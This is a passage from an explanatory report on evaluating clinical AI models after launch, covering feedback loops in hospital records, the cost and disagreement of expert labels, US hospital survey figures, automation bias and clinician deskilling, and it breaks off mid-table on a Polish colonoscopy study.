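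Retraining a model on readings influenced by its output would pass its errors to the next version. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using readings from clinicians who have not seen the output, but these take extra expert time. Developers can create a similar loop by tuning a system to the scores of an AI judge.

Statisticians knew of a closely related problem, verification bias, long before machine learning. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe it as occurring when a test result affects whether a patient gets a definitive assessment, such as a biopsy. If doctors biopsy only the patients a model flags, the cancers it misses go unrecorded, at least for a while, and its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Feng and colleagues also point to circular definitions. An emergency doctor who knows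 that a model rated a patient at high risk of readmission may be more likely to readmit that patient, and the readmission then counts as a correct prediction.

### Retraining on the altered record

The changed record distorts the evaluation of a locked model but doesn't affect the model until somebody retrains it on that record. In some hospitals, the locally trained version 2 of Epic's sepsis model may learn from years of outcomes shaped by version 1's alerts.

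Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated repeated retraining with 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. They assumed that a patient wrongly predicted to die may receive palliative instead of curative care, and then does die. A wrong prediction of survival doesn't change the recorded outcome in this simulation, because the patient gets full treatment and dies anyway. In each new batch of patients, they took the survivors whom the model had predicted would die and relabelled each as a death with a fixed probability, which represented the clinician's trust in the model. They then updated the model, chose a new threshold meant to keep the false positive rate at 20%, and tested the updated model on patients with unchanged labels.

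With full trust in the model, the false positive rate rose with every update, while the AUC of a logistic regression model stayed stable. A simplified calculation shows how both can happen. Of 100 patients who would survive with ordinary care, the original model flags 20, and all 20 enter the record as deaths, leaving 80 recorded survivors. A new threshold that flags 20% of those 80 adds 16 patients, so the next version flags 36 of every 100 true survivors. The version after that flags 49. The model can rank patients in the same order throughout, which keeps the AUC constant, while each new threshold flags more of the patients who would have lived.

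Adam and colleagues prefer the false positive rate to the AUC because a hospital uses a model at one threshold, and the AUC does not depend on which one. Their advice is harder to follow outside a simulation. They could measure the actual false positive rate because they had kept a set of unaltered labels, but a hospital that computed the rate from its own records would get about 20% every time.

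The AUC sometimes fell too. One test used random forests (models that combine many decision trees) and data in date order from the late 1990s to 2019. Yearly updates beat a model frozen in 1997 when there was no feedback loop, but did worse than the frozen model when there was one. Retraining on the most recent year alone, which earlier research had recommended for coping with a new records system, was among the worst ways to update, because it discarded the older, cleaner data. Lowering clinicians' trust in the model slowed the damage. So did removing every patient the model had flagged from the new training data, which worked almost as well as knowing exactly which labels were wrong. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, which is accurate because it assumes that a mistaken prognosis is always fatal when the clinician believes it.

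### When several models share a record

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the opposite case, in which clinicians act on correct warnings and prevent the outcome. They used 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The final version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* summarises its results for three scenarios:

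- A hospital retrains a mortality model after using it. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
- A hospital uses a model for acute kidney injury and later builds a mortality model from the same records. The mortality model had 8% to 15% less specificity than it would otherwise have had.
- A hospital uses both models at once. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

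These losses are relative. In one retraining run in the preprint, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a drop of 17 percentage points, or 39% of the original value. That run assumed that clinicians prevented death after only 5% of correct warnings. Other runs assumed shares of up to 75%. Vaid and colleagues set the threshold after each retraining to catch 90% of deaths, and a model trained on even slightly distorted data has to raise many more false alarms to reach that target.

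In the second scenario, one model's use changes another model's data because the outcomes they predict are linked. Of 1,074 deaths in the mortality model's training data, 404 followed an acute kidney injury. When the kidney model's warnings prevented half of the injuries that it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data. The patients still looked gravely ill on admission, so the mortality model learned from cases in which patients with dangerous signs survived. Its AUC fell by only 0.03, from 0.86 to 0.83, so a developer who checked only that measure could be reassured.

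The main results for the first two scenarios also assume that 1% of the patients whom a model rates as low risk come to harm because staff pay them less attention. Part of the lost specificity may come from this assumed neglect rather than from successful treatment. The third scenario assumes that acting on one model's prediction changes the patient enough to make the other model's prediction invalid. Treating a failing kidney surely changes a patient's risk of death, but it doesn't necessarily make the earlier prediction worthless, so the figure of 28% probably overstates the interference. The study is good evidence that small changes to the labels can cause large losses at a fixed threshold, but it doesn't establish how large the losses are on any actual ward.

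### Recording use and correcting the figures

The simplest remedy is to record which clinicians saw which predictions and what they did next. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls for health systems to track the people whom predictions affect. Software can log when an alert appeared on a screen, but it is harder to find out whether the alert changed the doctor's decision, since the doctor may have already decided to order antibiotics, for example.

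A good log makes further corrections possible, but it does not repair the data by itself. Vaid and colleagues tried adding a variable that marked patients whose care had changed because of a prediction, and separately tried leaving those patients out of retraining. Neither method fully restored specificity in the retraining scenario, and neither made a noticeable difference at high intervention rates in the scenario with linked diseases. Using treatment as an extra input can even be counterproductive, as Ansari and colleagues explain. Sicker patients get more treatment, so an ordinary predictive model may learn to associate treatment with danger and then predict a higher risk for patients whom the treatment has made safer.

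Their alternative is to estimate how many outcomes the alerts prevented and put those outcomes back. Let C be the change in the rate of sepsis that the model caused. In the example, the rate fell from 10% to 6%, so C = −0.04. The corrected figures are:

PPV = P(sepsis | alert) − C / P(alert) = 0.235 + 0.04 / 0.17 = 0.47

Sensitivity = 1 − P(sepsis, no alert) / [P(sepsis) − C] = 1 − 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.80

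These are the true values from the first column of the table. But nobody observes the 10%. Ansari and colleagues estimate C by multiplying the treatment's effect on those who receive it by the share of patients treated, then taking the difference between the periods before and after deployment. If the hospital believed the alerts had prevented 20 cases instead of 40, it would calculate a sensitivity of 75% and a predictive value of 35%.

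An accurate estimate of the treatment effect requires that the hospital has measured everything that influences both the decision to treat and the outcome, and no test can confirm that it has. The method also assumes that each patient receives a single prediction and that the model influences care only through its alerts. A sepsis score that the software recalculates throughout the stay, and that doctors can read at any time, meets neither condition. So far the evidence for the method comes only from simulations, where its estimates were close to the true figures.

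### Withheld alerts and randomised trials

Hospitals can avoid most of these assumptions by withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients. The model still calculates a score for each of these patients, but nobody sees it, so the score does not affect the patient's outcome and the hospital can compare the two.

Withholding alerts can harm patients. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 10 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 62 cases of sepsis, which means withholding alerts from about 620 patients at the example's 10% rate. The model would have flagged around 49 of those cases, and treatment would have prevented about 25 of them. Ansari and colleagues regard this as a perpetual or recurring randomised trial and object on ethical grounds that once an alert is part of standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk. The objection is weaker while nobody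 knows whether the alerts help patients, as is the case for most cleared devices. A silent trial before launch collects the same evidence without taking alerts away from anyone, but it can't detect later changes.

In a cluster-randomised trial, some groups of clinicians get access to the model and others don't, and researchers compare the outcomes of all their patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether deployment is safe, because it would reveal a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy that accuracy figures don't show. However, a trial typically takes a year or more, as *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out, and the model may be out of date by the end. Comparing outcomes before and after launch costs less, but any other change in the hospital over the same period can produce or hide a difference.

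### Six monitoring procedures compared

Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, compared methods of monitoring a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one. All the methods use a CUSUM chart, which adds up the model's errors beyond an agreed tolerance and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. The methods differ in what they check and in whether clinicians choose the follow-up or the hospital assigns it at random.

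| What the chart checks | If clinicians choose | If the hospital randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Needs a preliminary study of who gets follow-up, and a real chance of either option for every patient | Needs only known odds of each option |
| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | The same, plus a limit for each subgroup | The same, plus a limit for each subgroup |
| Overconfident predictions in any subgroup | Needs no preliminary study | Needs no special assumption |

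All three charts in the middle column also assume that the hospital has recorded every factor that affects both the follow-up and the outcome. The charts of predictive values correct for the clinicians' choices by weighting patients. A patient who had a one-in-ten chance of getting a follow-up appointment and got it counts ten times, to represent similar patients who did not. The weights become unstable when clinicians nearly always follow the model, because there are hardly any exceptions to count, so an accurate model that people trust is harder to monitor this way.

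Feng and colleagues ran simulations in which the true risk suddenly increased for all patients or for a subgroup. A chart that ignored the feedback loop gave the fastest alarm when the change affected everyone, partly because the predictive value had already dropped on deployment. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the charts that adjusted for the loop, the check for overconfidence consistently detected change best. It worked about as well with the clinicians' own choices as with random assignment, which suggests that a hospital may not always need to randomise.

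Randomisation even slowed detection when the change affected patients without follow-up, because it left fewer of them to observe. An alarm from the check for overconfidence means that predictions are too extreme for some group of patients, possibly a small one, but a hospital can't convert it into a sensitivity or predictive value to report. The alarm may also go off because the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

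### Testing for a loop with random predictions

Someone must suspect a loop before using any of these methods. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test for whether predictions influence outcomes, to be run before anyone trains or deploys a model. Researchers assign each case a positive or negative prediction by coin toss, let people act on it, and compare the two groups' outcomes. Because the predictions are unrelated to the patients, any systematic difference in outcomes must come from the predictions.

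If the outcome occurs in a share α₀ of one group and α₁ of the other, their estimate of the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

If random alerts cut the rate of sepsis from 10% to 5%, the formula gives about 213 patients per group. A cut from 10% to 9% requires about 6,600. At these sizes, the expected test statistic only just reaches the significance threshold, so a study would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires groups about twice as large. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects too small to find with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability". Their test compares only averages, so it can also miss a loop that helps some patients and harms others.

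Random predictions raise a more serious ethical problem than withheld alerts, because they give the doctor false information, while a patient without an alert still gets the doctor's unaided judgement. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to let researchers tell an intensive care team, at random, that a patient is going to die. The test might be acceptable for low-stakes predictions, such as which patients will miss an appointment. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried it on data from a Japanese online clothing shop, where an item's position on the page served as the prediction and a click was the outcome. With 100,000 cases from the men's section, the test detected the effect about half the time.

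### Whether hospitals have measured these loops

Gower-Winter and Krempl used the shop data as a substitute because they knew of no dataset designed to study how predictions influence outcomes. Similarly, none of the hospital studies followed a loop through an actual hospital, from the prediction to the changed treatment and then to a worse evaluation or a worse retrained model. Adam, Vaid and their colleagues used real patients' records but invented the clinicians' responses and the effects of treatment. Feng and colleagues simulated their data, and van Amsterdam and colleagues offer proofs and numerical experiments.

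Hospitals buy these models so that clinicians will act on them, treatments prevent some of the predicted outcomes, and the record stores whatever happened. These steps are not in much doubt, but nobody has established how large their combined effect is, and it could be small wherever clinicians ignore most alerts. A hospital could measure the effect directly by withholding alerts at random and comparing the model's accuracy in patients with and without alerts. If it then retrained one copy of the model on each group and tested both on new patients without alerts, it would also learn how much the loop degrades the next version.

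## Why expert review runs short after launch

To measure whether a feedback loop or anything else has changed a system's accuracy, a hospital needs recent cases with trustworthy answers. Hospitals often stop producing those answers after launch, so a system can lose its validation even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

Suppose that in 2023 a hospital validated software that reads retinal photographs, using images from its own clinic. By 2026 the clinic has new cameras and younger patients, and the maker has updated the software twice. The 2023 accuracy figures may still hold, but the hospital can't know unless an ophthalmologist has graded recent photographs. Without those grades, sensitivity could have fallen by ten points and the hospital would have no evidence of it.

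### The price of a label

Flanders and colleagues call the time and expertise needed for manual review prohibitive. They studied a commercial tool for detecting bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans, and just under 5% of the scans were positive. At that rate, a radiologist would have to read about 1,300 randomly chosen scans to find the 62 or so true cases needed for even a rough estimate of sensitivity. If we assume each scan takes five minutes, a single estimate for one tool would take about 108 hours.

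Reviewers save time by reading reports instead of images, or by choosing which cases to read. Two radiologists on the team reviewed 1,726 of 29,766 report summaries, mostly ones where the tool and the report seemed to disagree. They could not score 236 of these (14%) because the wording was ambiguous or incomplete, as when a report says only "no change". The share is probably lower among reports that agree with the tool.

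Flanders and colleagues also describe a larger project by Rohren and colleagues, covering 332,809 head CTs from 37 radiology practices. Experts checked the images and reports of 200 scans, all from the 13,569 that the tool had marked positive. Such a sample can show how many alerts were false, but it can't be used to measure sensitivity because it contains no bleeds that the tool missed. Better sampling can reduce the number of expert readings a hospital needs, but the hospital will still need some.

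### Waiting for the outcome

Other labels cost little but arrive late. Clalit's model predicts hospital admission over the coming year, so nobody can fully check a score from January 2026 until January 2027. If a developer updated such a model every six months, it would replace each version before that version's outcomes were complete. Missed cancers can take even longer to come to light, and a different hospital may find them.

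Checking early also introduces error. If 12% of patients are admitted to hospital over a year at an even rate, only 3% will have been admitted after three months. An analyst who assumes the rest will not be admitted that year will conclude that a perfectly calibrated model of one-year risk overstates it fourfold.

### What sixteen radiologists described

Even when the answer is available immediately, someone has to find time to record it. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists, six in the United States and ten in Europe, between April and June 2024. Ten of them were not monitoring AI, largely because their projects were still in early evaluation. The study is therefore weak evidence that hospitals neglect systems already in routine use, but it is more useful for understanding how radiologists check AI and what makes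 it difficult.

Departments usually reviewed past cases by hand, comparing the AI's result with the radiologist's report. One department made this easier by having radiologists add a structured code to each chest X-ray report. Some saved doubtful cases to a shared folder, sent them to the vendor or reported them through a form reached by QR code. Two surveyed staff and patients. For tools that measure anatomy, such as the outline of the heart, a professional corrected the measurements and the department discussed the corrections at governance meetings. Only one radiologist, in the United States, described using software to extract diagnoses from reports. Few departments used statistics to monitor inputs or outputs.

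The most common complaint was a lack of time and money. One European radiologist recalled, "I had to do it voluntarily without getting paid for this work." Several said that colleagues did not record errors consistently, even with an agree-or-disagree button. One pointed out that people tend to click when the AI is wrong and ignore it when it is right, which biases the count. Another objected that clicking on every scan adds to radiologists' workload, which hospitals buy AI to reduce.

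Patients' ethnicity and other demographic details were also often missing, which makes bias hard to check. Data-protection reviews delayed data sharing with vendors, and one vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring. Radiologists lacked an agreed definition of an "AI adverse event", so they did not know what to report or to whom.

Sixteen interviews cannot give a rate for the profession. Chow and Lee looked for radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, and 20 of the 36 they approached declined or never replied. Chow conducted the interviews, worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the participants. But if these radiologists struggle to find the time, colleagues who are less interested in AI probably struggle at least as much.

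### Text by the million

Radiologists write reports whether or not anyone monitors the AI, so its output can be compared with theirs, but an AI scribe's note has no equivalent to compare it with. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a scribe vendor that handles a million encounters a week, apparently by the vendor's own count. Reviewing 1% of those notes at ten minutes each would occupy about 42 clinicians full time.

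The volume of notes matters less for estimating an average. A random sample of 400 notes gives the share with a given fault to within about five percentage points, whether the vendor produces ten thousand notes a week or a million. Rare faults are harder to measure. If clinicians read 300 random notes and find no dangerous omission, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 out of a million notes a week. A cardiology clinic also can't learn much about its own notes from a vendor-wide average. Other models are appealing as graders largely for these reasons.

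Some hospitals have adopted generative AI without consistently evaluating the simpler predictive models they use. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals had a language model integrated with their records system in 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive models but did not consistently evaluate them, 28% had already integrated a language model.

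### When the launch team leaves

The vendor's engineers, the project manager and the clinician who argued for the purchase may have no role after launch. One radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues said an AI project succeeds only with a champion to push it forward, "because the amount of work is unbelievable". Another had found that colleagues stop giving feedback unless they regularly hear what came of it. Monitoring that relies on one motivated person is likely to lapse when that person changes jobs, although the interviews don't show how often this happens.

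Assigning formal responsibility for evaluating a model helps only partly, because a committee can be accountable for the model without any of its members having paid time to label cases. In 2024, 74% of US hospitals using predictive models said that more than one person or body was accountable for evaluating them, and only 3% named nobody, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology.

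Small hospitals have fewer staff and fewer cases. A hospital with one radiologist has no second reader, and many small hospitals have no data analyst. If a small hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 2% develop sepsis, it needs about three years to collect 62 cases, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. Some European radiologists in the interview study wanted regional networks to take on the work, so that small sites could share expertise and test cases.

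### What US hospitals report

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about information technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025) is ONC's analysis of the answers on AI. The share of hospitals with predictive AI in their records system rose from 66% to 71%. The association asked those hospitals how many of their models they had evaluated on local data.

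| Local evaluation | All or most models | Some or few | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | not given |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | not given |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The often-quoted 79% for monitoring after launch is the sum of the first two columns in the last row, with a one-point difference due to rounding. It includes hospitals that monitored only a few of their models, while the 58% counts only those that monitored all or most. Everson and colleagues report a lower figure, 53%, for the same survey and year, probably mainly because they also included hospitals whose models run outside the records system. By their count, 32.6% of hospitals using predictive models did none of the three kinds of evaluation for most of their models. There is no 2023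 figure for monitoring because the question was new in 2024.

Two figures are easy to confuse with ONC's. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were *not* comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis, which is nearly the opposite of ONC's 58%. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) gives 44% for in-house evaluation in 2023, which matches ONC's figure for bias, not its higher figure for accuracy.

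The gap between independent hospitals and members of multi-hospital systems is wide, and for accuracy and bias it grew.

| All or most models evaluated | Independent, 2023 | Independent, 2024 | System members, 2023 | System members, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 41% | 66% | 76% |
| Bias | 30% | 31% | 46% | 62% |
| Monitoring after launch | not asked | 38% | not asked | 62% |

Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use predictive AI (37% in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in a system), so the monitoring comparison leaves most of them out. Size made less difference than system membership, with 53% of small hospitals and 65% of large ones monitoring all or most of their models.

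Part of the gap may come from the wording of the questionnaire, which covered evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system". A hospital in a chain of forty could answer yes because of a test at the chain's flagship, while an independent hospital could count only its own work. A test elsewhere in the chain is better than none, but accuracy can differ a great deal between sites, as it did with the sepsis models.

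More recent figures are scarce. The American Hospital Association sent hospitals its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), but the results on AI monitoring do not appear to be public yet. In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies published up to January 2026 and identified four main gaps in oversight, including weak surveillance after launch and unequal capacity between hospitals. The review synthesizes earlier work, so it doesn't update the percentages.

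All these percentages come from hospitals' own reports, usually completed by the chief information officer, and only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. ONC weighted the answers to resemble all hospitals, but weighting can't correct the bias if better-organised hospitals were more likely to reply. A hospital could count a single check soon after launch as "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". The answers don't show how many cases anyone reviewed, how recently, against which reference standard, or whether a bad result would have led to action. The question also covers billing and scheduling models but leaves out generative tools.

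The 18% who answered "don't know" about monitoring may be the most informative group, because the form went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology. Only about 3% said that nobody was monitoring the models.

### When the experts disagree

More expert labels would help only to the extent that the experts are right, or at least consistent. In the audit of 124 urology consultations, the three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on the AI auditor's flags, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments it was scored against.

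Researchers usually put such words to values of Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the usual scale, "slight to fair" covers values up to 0.40. Suppose two urologists each call 30% of flags meaningful. If they chose at random, they would agree on 58% of flags (0.3² + 0.7²). With a kappa of 0.2, they would agree on 66%. A program that copied the first urologist perfectly would therefore score 66% when judged by the second.

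Experts agree more on some tasks. *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models* reports kappas of 0.54 for ratings of AI answers to general urology questions and 0.68 for answers to guideline-based questions. Most disagreements were over whether an answer was "acceptable" or "excellent", where a mistake matters least.

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, pairs of specialists scored AI scribe notes and clinicians' notes from 97 visits. Agreement was high on every criterion in general medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and orthopaedics, but only moderate on 4 of 11 criteria in paediatrics and 6 of 11 in cardiology. The study used a more forgiving index, r_WG, which compares the spread of two ratings with the spread expected from random scoring. On a five-point scale, two raters who differ by a full point on every note still get 0.75 under the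 usual formula, which counts as "high" agreement. Because the index is more forgiving, the study's results don't contradict the urology audit.

Some disagreements between reviewers have a right answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care. If two reviewers differ, one has misread the note, and a third can settle the matter. But competent clinicians can reasonably differ on whether a note is complete enough. Forcing a single answer to that question hides their disagreement, and the hospital may later mistake a change of reviewer for a change in the software.

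### Tired readers

The same expert's performance can also vary within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. They also cite a study of radiology residents whose performance declined over each working day, partly recovered after the midday break, and recovered less towards the end of the week.

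Time of day is only a proxy for fatigue, and a workshop differs from a clinic. Mou and colleagues' experiments don't show how large the effect is in practice, because they simulated their chest X-ray experts and deliberately exaggerated the decline. But hospitals that fit expert review around clinical work may well get many of their labels from people at the end of a shift.

When a radiologist's accuracy varies, a stable model can appear to change. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the model flags 80 of the 100 with disease and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Suppose one radiologist labels every scan without seeing the model's output. We assume that she recognises 90% of disease at any hour, that her specificity falls from 83% to 72% over the morning, as in the workshop, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

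| | Perfect labels | Early morning | Late morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans labelled as disease | 100 | 243 | 342 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 80 | 87 | 97 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 36% | 28% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 47% | 51% | 57% |

The model is the same in every column. Because most scans are healthy, even a modest share of healthy scans mislabelled as disease outnumbers the real cases, and the model appears to miss disease when it correctly calls those scans healthy. If a hospital collected one batch of labels early in the morning and the next batch late, it would see sensitivity fall by eight points and predictive value rise by six. Workshop cases may be harder than ordinary ones, in which case the distortion would be smaller in practice. If the radiologist and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the labelling errors can instead make the model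 look better than it is.

Labelling more scans in the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. Keeping the same readers, hours and written criteria makes changes over time easier to interpret, though each measurement can still be wrong. Adding readers improves the labels. If their errors were independent, three early-morning radiologists voting by majority would reach a specificity of about 92%, and the model's measured sensitivity would rise from 36% to 51%. This is still far below the true 80%, and the vote requires three times as many expert hours.

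## How clinicians come to rely on the model and check it less

A hospital that can't pay experts to label past cases still has a clinician looking at most of the current ones. The radiologist who reads the scan, or the doctor who signs the AI scribe's note, is supposed to notice when the model is wrong. This check protects patients only if the clinician judges the case independently and still has the skill to do it well.

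Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after regular use of an aid. A radiologist can show automation bias on her first day with a new tool and still read as well as ever without it, whereas a deskilled radiologist would keep missing things after the tool was gone. A better screen design might reduce automation bias, but rebuilding lost skill takes practice.

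### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias by commission means acting on a wrong suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied it in a much-cited experiment, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

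| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced readers | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced readers | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave more wrong ratings than right ones. The table doesn't show how the same readers would have rated the 12 misleading mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave. The error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong suggestion can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but it doesn't show how often this will happen in a screening clinic.

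Qazi and colleagues tested written advice from a language model in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

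Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% when the advice included planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The errors were in three of the six cases. If they didn't affect scores on the other three, the raw gap of 11.6 points across all six cases corresponds to about 23 points on the cases with errors.

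This result shows that wrong advice did harm, but not that automation made the harm worse. Both groups had the same software, and only the accuracy of its advice differed. An out-of-date textbook might have misled the doctors just as badly. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would have to attribute the same wrong advice to a different source. Sánchez cites an experiment that did this, in which doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they thought the advice came from an AI system or a human expert.

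A mistaken model can still affect more cases than a mistaken colleague, because it can give the same wrong answer in every similar case, while a colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask her. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training helped at all.

### Missing what the system does not flag

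Automation bias by omission occurs when a clinician looks less carefully because the system raised no alarm. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

The same readers also worked unaided, so the drop is easier to attribute to the AI than the figures in the Dratsch experiment are. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. Readers who encounter such errors less often could do better or worse.

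If an AI flags 90 of every 100 cancers, then by the study's figures, readers would find about seven of the other ten without it and four with it. The harm from missing three more cancers could easily be smaller than the benefit of having the other 90 flagged, so omission bias doesn't by itself make a tool harmful. But because of this bias, a hospital can't estimate the combined performance of readers and AI by assuming that readers will catch the cancers the AI misses as often as they would unaided.

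Omissions are also hard to detect from records. When a radiologist disagrees with an alert, her report contradicts it, and software can count the contradiction. If she and the model both miss a tumour, the record shows agreement until the cancer is found some other way.

### Trust and acceptance

Clinicians get little practice in doubting a model that is usually right. If a model errs at random in 5% of cases, there is a 60% chance that its first ten answers to a clinician will all be correct. Dratsch and colleagues used a run of ten correct answers to establish credibility in their experiment. Outside an experiment, clinicians may never learn which answers were wrong.

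Even with prompt feedback, clinicians may still accept many wrong recommendations. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine doctors to accept or reject an AI recommendation on each of 21 short cases. After each case, the participants learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost points accordingly. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%).

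Before getting the feedback, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for other factors. But they often accepted advice that they trusted less, so a hospital can't learn how often its staff act on a tool's mistakes by asking how much they trust it. The participants in this pilot study came from a paid online panel, and nobody verified their credentials. The researchers also counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

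A clinician may also have a professional reason to agree with the AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker suggests that agreeing can feel less risky than overruling the AI and having to defend that decision if it turns out badly. Sánchez points out that the law doesn't clearly favour either course, because a doctor could be liable for following bad advice or for disregarding good advice.

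### Why override counts mislead

Hospitals can easily count overrides, the cases in which a clinician rejects or changes the model's output. Sánchez proposes override rates as a possible safety indicator, subject to testing. On their own, however, they can fall while patients are in more danger. (The numbers are invented.)

| Per 10,000 cases | At launch | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 500 | 1,000 |
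| Share that clinicians catch | 60% | 20% |
| Corrective overrides | 300 | 200 |
| Errors that reach patients | 200 | 800 |

The model's errors have doubled and four times as many now reach patients, but corrective overrides have fallen by a third, which a manager could reasonably take as a sign that the model had improved. The 20% catch rate is about the rate at which the inexperienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

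Real logs are harder still to interpret, because clinicians also override some correct outputs. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that clinicians correct, and w the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. Then:

Override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·w

Uncorrected model errors = e·(1 − c)

If w falls from 3% to 1% as staff come to trust the model more, total overrides in the example fall from 585 to 290. The hospital sees only this total, which depends on three numbers it doesn't know. A rise in overrides is just as ambiguous, because the model may have got worse, the staff may have become more attentive, or a new consultant may dislike the software.

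The model has already influenced clinicians' final decisions, so the hospital can estimate e and c separately only from cases that an expert judged without seeing the model's output.

### Adenoma detection at four Polish centres

The evidence on deskilling comes mainly from colonoscopy, where doctors' performance has a standard measure. An endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The standard measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer bowel cancers later. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

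Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then, as part of a trial, switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the launch and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the launch to allow for the endoscopists getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

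| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction of AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

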